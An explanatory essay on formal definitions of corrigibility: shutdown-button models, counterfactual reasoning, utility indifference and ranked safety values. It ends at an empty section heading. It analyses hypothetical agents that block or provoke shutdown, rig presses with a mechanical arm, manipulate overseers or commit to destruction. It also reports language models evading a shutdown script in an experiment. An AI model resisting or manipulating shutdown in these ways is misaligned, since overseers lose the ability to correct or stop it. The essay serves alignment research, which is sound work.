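# Conditional, causal and policy-level counterfactuals in formal definitions of corrigibility

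## The shutdown button and three ways to suppose it is pressed

An AI system is corrigible if the people in charge of it can correct it, change its goals or switch it off without resistance. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility*, defining a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. Nearly any goal creates these incentives. An agent built to fetch coffee, for example, will not fetch it once it is switched off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of changing an agent's goal, in which the new goal is to shut down at once. Much of the formal work therefore studies a single shutdown button as the smallest version of the problem.

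A formal account has to state what the agent should value if its overseer (the person or group entitled to correct it or shut it down) presses the button, and what it should value if the overseer does not. There is more than one way to suppose each case, and the choice affects whether the agent stands to gain from causing or preventing a press.

### A model in three steps

Soares and colleagues work with the simplest setting in which the problem appears. First, the agent takes an action a1. The overseer then either presses the button or leaves it alone, and the agent makes an observation o, which reveals whether the button was pressed (written Pr). Finally, the agent takes a second action a2. For each possible a1, the agent has a probability distribution p(o; a1) over observations, so it has beliefs about how its first action will affect the overseer.

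The agent maximises the expectation of a utility function U(a1, o, a2), and it plans backwards. For every a1 and o it finds the second action that scores best; call that A2(a1, o). It then picks the first action with the highest expected score, on the understanding that it will follow up in that way:

A1 = the a1 that maximises Σ_o p(o; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o))

The remaining problem is to combine two utility functions, U_N and U_S, into one U that meets five desiderata. The normal utility U_N is the designers' first attempt to write down what they want done, and they include a button because they do not trust U_N. The shutdown utility U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assume that someone can write U_S. They admit that this is unrealistic, because an agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its heavy machinery as soon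 as the signal came.

- **D1.** If the overseer presses the button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
- **D2.** U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
- **D3.** U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
- **D4.** U gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
- **D5.** Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

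Soares and colleagues deliberately word D2 and D3 in terms of incentives because they want a system that never searches for ways to manipulate the overseer. They reject leaving the incentive to deceive in place and adding a penalty for deception, since the agent would then have reason to search for ways of swaying the overseer that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) still defines corrigibility by all five desiderata. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 version is shorter. It requires that the agent shut down when the button is pressed, try neither to prevent nor to cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. D3 is the contested desideratum. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its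 own shutdown. That argument has some force for an agent that can tell what its actions will lead to, but the button is mainly there for cases where U_N is wrong and the agent, judging by U_N, sees no problem. Soares and colleagues were also concerned that an agent that wants the button pressed but cannot reach it might do harm on purpose to make its overseer press it.

In this model, the first action makes the press more or less likely through p(o; a1), and the press determines whether U is given by U_N or U_S. A designer who wants to keep the agent from steering towards one case or the other has to compare them. This requires saying what value U_N would have if the overseer did not press the button, and that condition can be interpreted in several ways.

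### The barometer and the storm

The stock illustration, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms. The needle has no effect on the weather. As a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this is

reading ← air pressure → storm

The following numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), which uses them for another graph of the same shape. Pressure is low on 20% of days. The needle reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Storms also occur on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. How likely is a storm, supposing that the needle reads low?

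**Conditioning** treats the low reading as something one has learned. The needle reads low on 26% of all days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and both the reading and the pressure are low on 18% of all days. A low reading therefore raises the probability of low pressure from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, about 0.69, and the probability of a storm to about 0.65. The general rule is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Conditioning changes the probability of everything that correlates with the reading, including its causes.

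**Intervening** means supposing that somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(storm | do(reading = low)), using the "do-operator". In the graph, the intervention deletes only the arrow from air pressure to reading. Air pressure keeps its probability of 0.2, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.26.

An intervention in Pearl's sense cuts a variable off from its old causes, and setting a barometer's needle by hand does not always do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the needle to match. The experimenter acts freely, but the reading still depends on the air pressure and so still correlates with storms.

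A **case-by-case counterfactual** concerns a particular occasion. Yesterday the needle read high and the day stayed dry. Would there have been a storm if the needle had read low? In the method given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one first updates on everything observed yesterday, including what it reveals about chance factors outside the graph, then sets the needle to low by intervention and recomputes the rest. Setting the needle changes nothing that affects the weather, so the probability of a storm is 0. The three ways of supposing a low reading therefore give storm probabilities of 0.65, 0.26 and 0.

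Pearl and his followers arrange these as a hierarchy, whose levels *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Someone who can answer questions at one level can answer those at the levels below it but, as *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes, generally not those above it. Suppose that 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, against 6% of people without exposure, and that exposure causes the difference. Ted was exposed and has cancer. Whether he would have escaped it without the asbestos is a question at the top level, and these statistics can't settle it. Perhaps 6% of people develop the disease whatever happens and another 5% only if exposed, in which case the probability that he would have escaped it is 5/11, or about 0.45. Or perhaps nobody develops it regardless, 11% do so only if exposed, and a different 6% only if not exposed,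 in which case the probability is 1. Both possibilities fit the statistics, and so does any probability in between. Choosing among them requires the equations that govern individual cases, so a designer who builds an agent around case-by-case counterfactuals needs a source for those equations.

### Asking about every policy at once

In all three readings, we suppose that a single event happens. Some definitions of corrigibility instead use the overseer's policy, a rule that assigns a response to every situation the overseer might meet. If the overseer can distinguish ten situations and can either press or not press the button in each, there are 2^10, or 1,024, policies. A policy-level definition requires that, for every policy the overseer might follow, the agent ends up doing what that policy calls for. Similar definitions range over the values the overseer might hold or the updates the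 overseer might make to the agent.

An expected utility weighs cases by their probability, so a rare failure lowers it only slightly, whereas a claim about every policy is false if it fails for even one, however unlikely the overseer is to adopt that policy. Considering every policy also reveals problems that supposing a press can hide. For example, an agent might be willing to obey any shutdown signal but have jammed the button. If we suppose that the signal arrives, the agent shuts down as it should, because the supposition has already removed the jam. Comparing an overseer who always presses with one who never presses reveals the jam, since the agent carries on in both cases. Definitions in causal models have a related aim. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following the overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them.

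Quantifying over policies still requires a choice between conditional and causal counterfactuals, because the definition has to specify what the world would be like if the overseer followed each policy. Learning that an overseer always presses the button is evidence that the overseer has seen something alarming, but setting that policy from outside is not. The definition also has to specify which policies to include. If the set contains rules that no human could carry out, the definition may be too strict. If the set is narrow, the agent may meet the definition while ignoring corrections that somebody would want to make.

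### Managing the news

Philosophers argued about the difference between conditioning and intervening long before anyone applied it to shutdown buttons. Evidential decision theorists think we should rate an action by how good things are likely to be given that we take it, while causal decision theorists think we should rate it by what it would bring about. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Owning one is evidence that I am rich, but buying one makes me poorer.

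The numbers in the barometer example come from a decision of this kind. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency without knowing it, and the deficiency both makes her eat bananas and gives her migraines. A banana has a utility of 1 for her and a migraine −20. If she conditions on eating a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 and her expected utility is about −12, against −2.4 for abstaining. If she treats eating as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way, so her expected utility is −4.2 if she eats the banana and −5.2 if she abstains. Most people would tell her to eat it, since abstaining would remove evidence of a deficiency without affecting the deficiency itself.

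Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, objects that noncausal decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means acting so as to receive good news about matters over which one has no control. Lewis had in mind variants of Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the thousand. Causal decision theorists take both, since the prediction is already made. Their opponents reply that people who take only the closed box end up richer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows that the debate continues.

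One defence of the evidential side is that an agent who knows she is choosing freely will already regard her own act as an intervention. Cheryl, while deliberating, would no longer treat her banana as a symptom, and the two theories would agree. Even if this defence works for Cheryl, it does not carry over to the button, because somebody else presses it. The press is also supposed to depend on how things are going, so an attentive overseer's press would carry information about the agent's performance.

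The correlation is therefore there by design, and how the agent treats it depends on the choice of supposition. The barometer's graph can also describe a machine at work, with a hidden fault in place of low pressure, a press in place of the low reading, a failed task in place of the storm, and the same probabilities as before. U_N is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Conditional on no press, the expected value of U_N is about 0.88, because the overseer's silence is a sign that no fault has occurred. Under do(no press), it is 0.74. For a particular run that the overseer did stop, with nothing else known about it, the expected value had it continued would have been about 0.35, because the press suggests a fault.

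Suppose the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed in exactly those runs that would fail. Success is then certain conditional on no press, so the first figure rises from 0.88 to 1. The second stays at 0.74, and no additional task succeeds. An agent that scores its actions by the first figure will give something up to arrange this, which violates D3.

A designer who wants the agent to suppose a press without treating it as evidence must also have it do the calculation before it updates on the press. This follows from a result that goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, which Fusco sets out in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. When an event has actually happened, "if it happened, X would follow" is true exactly when X does follow. So once an agent has conditioned on the event, its probability for that conditional is the ordinary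 conditional probability of X given the event.

Soares and colleagues found the problem in their own best candidate for U, which they tested on a coin toss and a mechanical arm that can press the button. They recognised the agent's behaviour as the policy that Lewis had criticised. They suggested that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but left the details to future work.

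## Why simply joining two goals makes the agent cause or prevent the press

The most direct way to build U is to set it equal to U_N if the button is not pressed and to U_S if it is, without using any counterfactual. The agent then weights each case by how likely it thinks that case is after its first action.

Soares and colleagues analyse this combination with a very simple U_S. It pays a fixed amount c if the agent responds to a press by shutting down, and some lower amount if the agent does anything else. On its own, U_S would produce the same behaviour for any two amounts in that order. Once the agent has to trade U_S off against U_N, the size of c matters. The agent will always respond to a press by shutting down and collecting c, so the expected utility of a first action a is

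E[U; a] = P(no press; a) · v(a) + P(press; a) · c

where v(a) is the value of a according to U_N if no press comes.

### Two theorems and three actions

Suppose the agent can choose between a default action and a blocking action, which is worse by U_N but makes a press less likely. Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues states that the agent prefers the blocking action if c is below some threshold. Theorem 2 states that the agent prefers a provoking action, which is worse by U_N but makes a press more likely, if c is above some threshold. Giving up value under U_N to make a press less likely (button-preventing) violates D2, and giving it up to make a press more likely (button-causing) violates D3.

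The proof is a short calculation. Let p be the chance that no press follows the default action, χ the cost of blocking according to U_N, and δ the amount by which blocking raises the chance of no press. Switching from the default to blocking changes the agent's expected utility by

δ · (v(blocking) − c) − p · χ

When the agent blocks, it gets v(blocking) instead of c in a fraction δ of runs, and it loses χ in the fraction p that would have had no press anyway. Lowering c makes the gain arbitrarily large without changing the loss, so the agent blocks whenever c is below v(blocking) − pχ/δ. If δ is instead the amount by which provoking increases the chance of a press, the same steps show that the agent provokes whenever c is above v(provoking) + pχ/δ.

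Take a default action worth 10 with a press chance of 0.1, a provoking action worth 9 with a press chance of 0.9, and a blocking action worth 9.5 that rules out a press. The expected utilities for three values of c are:

| Shutdown payoff c | Default | Provoking | Blocking | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 9.5 | blocks |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 | default |
| 20 | 11 | 18.9 | 9.5 | provokes |

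By the formulas above, this agent blocks the press if c is below 5 and provokes it if c is above 10.125. It behaves correctly for any value in between. Soares and colleagues would choose 10, which is in this range, because they set c to the highest U_N available if nobody presses the button.

The range is this wide only because interfering loses the agent so much utility. If blocking and provoking each reduced the agent's utility by 0.01 and changed the odds as before, c would have to lie between about 9.90 and 10.001. More capable agents will presumably find ways to interfere that lose less utility, so designers would have to set c most precisely for the agents that worry them most.

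Some actions that fit the theorems are harmless. For example, an agent might go to extra trouble to make a subagent obey shutdown commands, which could reassure the overseer and make them less likely to press the button. But the agent would have the same reason to deceive the overseer. The problem also doesn't depend on this particular U. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves related theorems about agents that meet only some innocuous-seeming conditions.

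### Why no constant stays right

Designers have to choose c before they know how well the agent will do. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent between shutdown and normal operation and then wins the lottery. It can now score much higher on U_N, so it has a reason to prevent a press. An agent that instead suffers a loss has a reason to cause a press.

The agent's choice in the example depends on the value of the default action, even if c stays at 10 and the alternatives keep the same costs and press chances. If the default rises to 30, it scores 28 (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10), while blocking scores 29.5. If the default falls to 4, it scores 4.6, while provoking scores 9.3. The agent leaves the button alone only while the default is worth between 9.875 and 15. The lower limit is 0.125 below c, so a minor setback would be enough to make this agent seek a press.

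A designer could recompute the payoff as the agent's prospects change, which is the job of the correction function in utility indifference.

### When only people can press the button

If the agent can reach the button, setting c too high merely makes the agent useless, because it switches itself off. The danger of deliberate harm arises when only a person can press the button.

Even a U_N that penalizes harm may not restrain the agent, because it applies only if no press comes. If c is 20, the default scores 11, and an action that provokes a press with probability 0.9 scores 18 plus a tenth of its value under U_N. The agent will therefore choose any such action worth more than −70 under U_N over the default, even though the default is worth 10. If an action makes a press certain, its value under U_N drops out of the sum, and this simple U_S does not depend on harm. The agent also has some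 reason to prefer serious harm to mild harm, because serious harm makes a press more likely.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal and putting obstacles in its way. For example, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the agent access in exchange for finished tasks. As long as the agent can't hack, its best route to shutdown is to do the work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous capability.

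Goldstein and Robinson also think that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. A designer could define it as using less computing power than some threshold, and train for it by rewarding the agent whenever it presses a button. Shutdown can also be completed. An agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips may keep counting them indefinitely because it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, whereas an agent that has shut down does nothing more. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had suggested that agents that prefer shutdown would probably do limited damage.

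The obvious objection is manipulation, which Goldstein and Robinson split into two worries: that such agents would harm us to get shut down, and that we would switch them off so often that they would be useless. They reply that a manipulative agent shows that its designers built the obstacles badly, and that the shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. Suppose an agent that should draw cute animals draws disturbing ones until somebody switches it off. The designers can adjust the next version so that it gains less from misbehaving than from drawing. One method is a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power to a level too low for further manipulation but delays full shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson add that a decisive objection would have to show that no set of obstacles can work.

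This reply is convincing for the disturbing pictures, where the harm is slight and ends with the press. It is much less convincing for an agent that could destroy something irreplaceable, because the harm comes before the shutdown and trying again does not undo it. People can usually respond to a threat from a machine by switching it off, but switching off this agent would achieve its goal. A slow shutdown helps if the overseers recognise the provocation and can cut the computing power in time. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their agent may not be very corrigible, because it might resist attempts to replace its goal.

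*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the proposal by making shutdown the agent's primary goal and the task its secondary goal. The agent sits in a weak inner sandbox (a restricted computing environment) within a much stronger outer one, with the button between them. Any capability that would worry the designers should let the agent escape the inner sandbox. To guard against manipulation, the designers could add puzzles about what other people are thinking. Solving these would open the inner sandbox and be easier than manipulating a real person.

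Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody following this scheme would ever create a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that the designers foresee every dangerous capability, that capabilities grow without large jumps, that the agent presses the button as soon as it can, and that people then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last may be the hardest to satisfy, since a company whose product keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox. The agent may also neglect its task to look for a way out, or shut itself down in some destructive way. To discourage destructive shutdowns, Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

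### Ranking goals instead of balancing them

Conitzer's agent ranks its goals strictly instead of adding them together, and it turns to the task only if it fails to shut down. In such a ranking, which philosophers call lexical or lexicographic, no gain in a lower goal makes up for any loss in a higher one, so the designer does not need to balance their payoffs.

A designer can also give obedience top priority instead of shutdown. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that if utility is the sum of two independent terms, one for shutdown and one for the task, the agent can't be both useful and easy to shut down. In their alternative, the agent prefers to be off if the person says "shut down" and on if the person says "don't shut down", and following the instruction takes priority over any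 amount of task success. "Non-Archimedean" refers to number systems in which one quantity can be infinitely larger than another.

Ranking obedience first secures D1 but does not by itself secure D2. The agent in the example would obey a press after any of the three actions, so all of them tie on obedience and the agent chooses between them by task value. If a run that ends in shutdown has no task value, the default is worth 9 and blocking the press is worth 9.5, so the agent blocks it.

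Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* therefore ranks several safety values above the task. The setting is a version of the off-switch game, in which an assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for a person to approve the action, or switch itself off. Neither player sees everything. Nayebi's values are, in order:

1. **Deference.** The assistant scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
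2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing a set of other measures, such as whether a press remains possible, compared with doing nothing.
5. **Usefulness.** This is the ordinary task, with a limit B on how much it can be worth.

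Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in the one-round game waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and only then maximises usefulness. In 2026 slides, Nayebi adds that this holds whatever policy the human player follows. It helps explain this result that the assistant earns its most important point just for waiting, whatever the human does next.

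Nayebi implements the ranking as a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that usefulness cannot outweigh the rest. This works only because usefulness has a limit. A task of unlimited value would outweigh any finite penalty. The required gap between the weights also depends on the smallest penalty that caution imposes. If usefulness ranges up to 20 and the smallest penalty is 0.1, the weight on caution must be more than 400 times the weight on usefulness (2 × 20 / 0.1). If the smallest penalty is 0.001, it must be more than 40,000 times as large. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up in such cases.

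Caution is supposed to stop the agent from causing a press, but the proposal seems weakest here. Nayebi writes that caution penalises any change in the probability of a press. But the suggested measure takes the highest probability of shutdown over everything the environment, including the overseer, might do. Read literally, this measure would change if the agent jammed the switch, but not if it frightened the overseer into pressing a working one.

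A measure of the actual probability of a press would cover the case of the frightened overseer, but its result would depend more on the comparison with doing nothing. If an idle agent also faced a press chance of 0.1, the default action in the example would incur no penalty. If nobody would stop an idle agent, the default action would count as a disturbance, and a cautious agent would favour the blocking action. A measure of switch access would still penalise an agent that blocked the press by breaking the switch, but not one that did so by calming the overseer with true statements.

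Nayebi bounds the probability of failure over many rounds in terms of the errors in the agent's learned values and planning. D4 holds because the theorem assumes that any subagent inherits the same five values. The theorem also requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest possible one-round score, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward in the next round relative to one now. One margin is smaller than the weight on caution, while the largest score is more than four times that weight, because caution has the smallest weight of the four safety values. So 2γ/(1−γ) must be below 1/4, and γ must therefore be below 1/9. Such a low discount factor has little effect on the safety values, which mostly concern a single round, but it has a large effect on the task, because a reward two rounds away counts for less than an eightieth of an immediate one.

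Corrigibility does not guarantee that an agent benefits people on balance. To show a net benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer shuts the agent down whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

A designer would also have to get a real system to follow the ranking. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. As Thorstad recounts, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still evaded shutdown in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

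Benavoli and colleagues note that, in the same experiment, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is meant to take priority. Some of the resistance may have come from confusion, since a team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

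## Utility indifference: compensation computed by conditioning

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) was the first to propose a payoff that adjusts itself. Its motivating case is an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, watched by a person who can detonate explosives to destroy it. A capable AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, seizing the detonator would complicate its plan for no benefit. If it did defect, it would probably leave the detonator alone, and the person could still use it.

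People had also suggested giving the AI a false belief that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, argues for changing the AI's values instead, because "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms and planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable results.

### Paying for the lost utility

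In Armstrong's design, the shutdown signal travels along a wire, and at some point a chance event either lets it through or blocks it. The designers make blocking extremely unlikely, so the button works in practice. They then change the AI's utility in every world where the signal gets through:

new utility = old utility − E[U | through, history so far] + E[U | blocked, history so far]

The history includes everything that happened before the chance event. If the AI expects a utility of 8 when the event blocks the signal and 0 when it doesn't, it receives an extra 8 when the signal gets through, so both cases are worth 8. The formula makes the two cases equal in this way for every history. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the event then don't depend on how likely the signal is to get through.

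Designers can make this change without knowing the AI's goals or what it would count as a successful defection. Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement as the chance event, so that its odds stay constant and the formula stays defined. If the AI worked out that the event could never block the signal, the formula would average over worlds with a total probability of zero, which means dividing zero by zero. In practice, people probably could not sort all possible worlds by their histories. The AI could do it better, but Armstrong warns that giving it the job is potentially dangerous.

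Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, restates the proposal for two utility functions. The agent maximises U_N if no press comes and U_S + θ if one does, where

θ = (highest expected U_N the agent can attain) − (highest expected U_S it can attain)

Armstrong's own offset is slightly different because it compares expected utilities with and without the signal for the same history. According to Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, raised an objection to the θ version. It applies when the agent makes several decisions in a row, because θ changes with the agent's prospects.

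Suppose the agent can attain 10 by U_N and 4 by U_S, so θ is 6. It may soon win a lottery that would raise the attainable U_N to 30 and θ to 26. After a win, the agent would be indifferent to a press. Before the draw, however, it evaluates the future with θ = 6, so it values a press after a win at 4 + 6 = 10, compared with 30 for no press. It therefore has a reason to jam the button now, although it would have no reason to do so after a win. Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it disapproves of how its later selves will choose.

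The designers could instead build the future values of θ into the utility function. But this agent would sell its shutdown hardware if the sale raised the attainable U_N from 10 to 11, even if it also lowered the attainable U_S from 4 to −96. After the sale, θ would be 11 − (−96) = 107 and a press would be worth −96 + 107 = 11, so the agent would gain 1 whether or not anyone pressed the button. Because θ offsets every loss of U_S, the agent behaves as if U_N were its entire utility function, and it won't keep a shutdown function that lowers U_N at all. The moral given on Arbital is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

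### The correction function

Soares and colleagues build the changing offset into the utility function of their three-step model. They define U as

- U_N(a1, o, a2) if the overseer does not press the button
- U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if the overseer does

with the correction function

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

Both expectations suppose that the agent has taken the first action a1 and condition on what the overseer then does. U_S no longer has to be a fixed payoff and can depend on the first action, for example by penalising an agent that has built a successor without a shutdown function.

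The first term of f is a bonus that compensates the agent for the U_N it could have expected without a press, which removes the reason to prevent one. The second is a penalty that subtracts whatever the agent expects to gain from U_S, which removes the reason to cause a press.

In the previous section's example, an agent with a fixed shutdown payoff c blocked the press when c was 0 and provoked it when c was 20. The default action is worth 10 by U_N, so its correction f is 10 when c is 0 and −10 when c is 20, which makes a press worth 10 in both cases. Whatever c is, the default scores 10, provoking scores 9 and blocking scores 9.5. If all three values rise or fall by the same amount, as with a lottery win, the default still comes first.

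Blocking makes a press impossible, so the penalty term for that action, which is an average over cases where a press occurs, is undefined. This is harmless because the agent never receives the compensation. When an action makes a press certain, the bonus term is undefined and the agent always receives the compensation. Armstrong's warning about dividing zero by zero therefore applies here too, and the designers would need a separate rule for such actions.

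The point at which the agent calculates its compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version for an agent that learns its goals from people. When this agent reaches a state where someone can shut it down, it receives the reward it would have expected from that state onwards. Suppose it could get 10 by staying away from the shutdown button but only 7 once someone can press it. Compensation of 7 leaves it with a reason to take another route or turn itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests compensating the agent with the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

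### Why the definition is not circular

The definition of f looks circular because the expected U_S after a press depends on what the agent will do then, which depends on U, which contains f.

The circle breaks because f depends only on the first action. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f(a1) is a constant, and adding the same number to every option does not change which option is best. The calculation can therefore go in this order:

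1. For each observation that includes a press, find the second action that maximises U_S.
2. For each observation without a press, find the second action that maximises U_N.
3. Use these to work out the two expectations in f for every first action.
4. Choose the first action with the highest expected U.

An agent that acts and observes many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, which makes the bookkeeping much longer.

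### Why the odds of a press drop out

The central result, Theorem 4, takes only a few lines to derive. If no press comes, U is simply U_N, so its expected value is E[U_N | no press; a1]. If a press comes, the expected value is

E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)
= E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]
= E[U_N | no press; a1]

The two cases are worth the same, so their average is the same too, however likely each one is. For every first action,

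E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

The probability of a press has disappeared from the agent's calculation, as intended. So has U_S.

The agent satisfies D1 because f is constant after a press, so the agent picks the second action that is best by U_S (Theorem 3). It also satisfies D5 on one reading of "otherwise maximise U_N". By Theorem 5, it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser that believed no press would come, and if none comes, it continues to maximise U_N.

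D2 and D3 are harder to judge. The agent won't accept a lower E[U_N | no press; a1] to change the odds of a press, so it won't cause or prevent a press in the way a fixed payoff encourages. But it will do anything that raises this conditional expectation, including some things that involve the button.

The word "believed" in Theorem 5 needs care. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show when an agent that ignores an event behaves like one that thinks it impossible. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who receives a fixed sum whenever the coin lands heads, since no bet can affect what they get in that case. In general, if an agent receives a constant c when an event Z happens and a reward R when it does not, its expected reward is

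P(Z) · c + (1 − P(Z)) · E[R | not Z]

If the agent cannot influence P(Z), only the last factor can vary, and the agent ranks its options as if Z were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event "unriggable". A press is not unriggable, but the correction function still removes P(Z) from the sum by setting the payoff after a press equal to E[U_N | no press; a1]. However, an agent that can influence the press can also influence that conditional expectation, by affecting which runs end in a press.

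### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 under U_N for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can watch the toss, in which case the shutdown button is not pressed, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, the absence of a press gives no information about the coin, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

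If it builds the arm, half of all runs have heads and no press, and the other half have tails and a press. The only runs without a press are those with heads, so

P(heads | no press; arm) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1

and the expected value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent builds the arm. In the runs where the coin lands tails, it shuts down, and f pays it as if it had won. The coin still lands heads only half the time.

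The agent is, in Lewis's phrase, managing the news, and it would build the arm even if doing so lowered U_N by 4 however the coin lands. The arm would still score 6, compared with 5 for watching. But the U_N actually achieved would be 6 on heads and −4 on tails, an average of 1, whereas watching would average 5.

Theorem 4 does not rule this out, because it measures the loss from an action using the same conditional expectation that the arm inflates. The agent therefore counts the arm as a gain of 5.

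A more general version of the toss shows what the correction function leaves out. Let h be the chance of a press if the coin lands heads and t the chance of a press if it lands tails. The agent's score is

10 × (1 − h) / [(1 − h) + (1 − t)]

| Chance of a press on heads | Chance of a press on tails | Overall chance of a press | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
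| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The correction function makes the agent indifferent to how often the overseer presses the button, but the agent still cares about the circumstances in which the overseer presses it. As long as h and t are equal, the agent doesn't care whether a press is impossible or almost certain, but it does care about the difference between h and t.

The incentive grows with the size of the gamble. A project that yields 1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise nothing, is worth 1 on average. But if the agent attaches an arm that presses the button whenever the project fails, the project scores 1,000, and the agent will choose it over a safe project worth 999. Soares and colleagues conclude that such an agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

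### Removing a press on good news

The last row of the table is the reverse of the arm. Suppose somebody has already installed a mechanism that presses the button if the coin lands heads. The button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands tails, so the agent scores 0. If it removes the mechanism, it scores 5. It would therefore give up almost 5, measured by U_N, to remove the mechanism, which violates D2.

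The mechanism could also be a person. People may be alarmed by some of the outcomes that U_N rates most highly. If the overseers tend to shut the agent down when it receives what it considers very good news, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency, for example by influencing the overseers. This is arguably worse than building the arm, because it makes the overseers less likely to press the button in the cases it is meant for.

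### When the agent cannot reach the button

Soares and colleagues point out that if only people can press the button, the agent might commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever things go less than perfectly.

Suppose the agent commits to wrecking a laboratory if the coin lands tails, that this is worth −100 by U_N, and that the overseer will respond with a press 99% of the time. Half of all runs have heads and no press. Another 0.5% have tails, a wrecked laboratory and no press. The score is

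(0.5 × 10 + 0.005 × (−100)) / 0.505 ≈ 8.9

which is well above the 5 for watching. With these odds, the agent will make the commitment as long as the damage is worth less than 495 by U_N. The more reliably the overseer responds to destruction, the less the agent counts the destruction against its plan.

A better U_S would not help. Unlike a fixed shutdown payoff, it could take harm into account. But even if U_S rated a wrecked laboratory at minus a billion, the agent would still go ahead, because the correction function subtracts the expected U_S after a press and so cancels the whole penalty.

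### The same toss with Armstrong's wire

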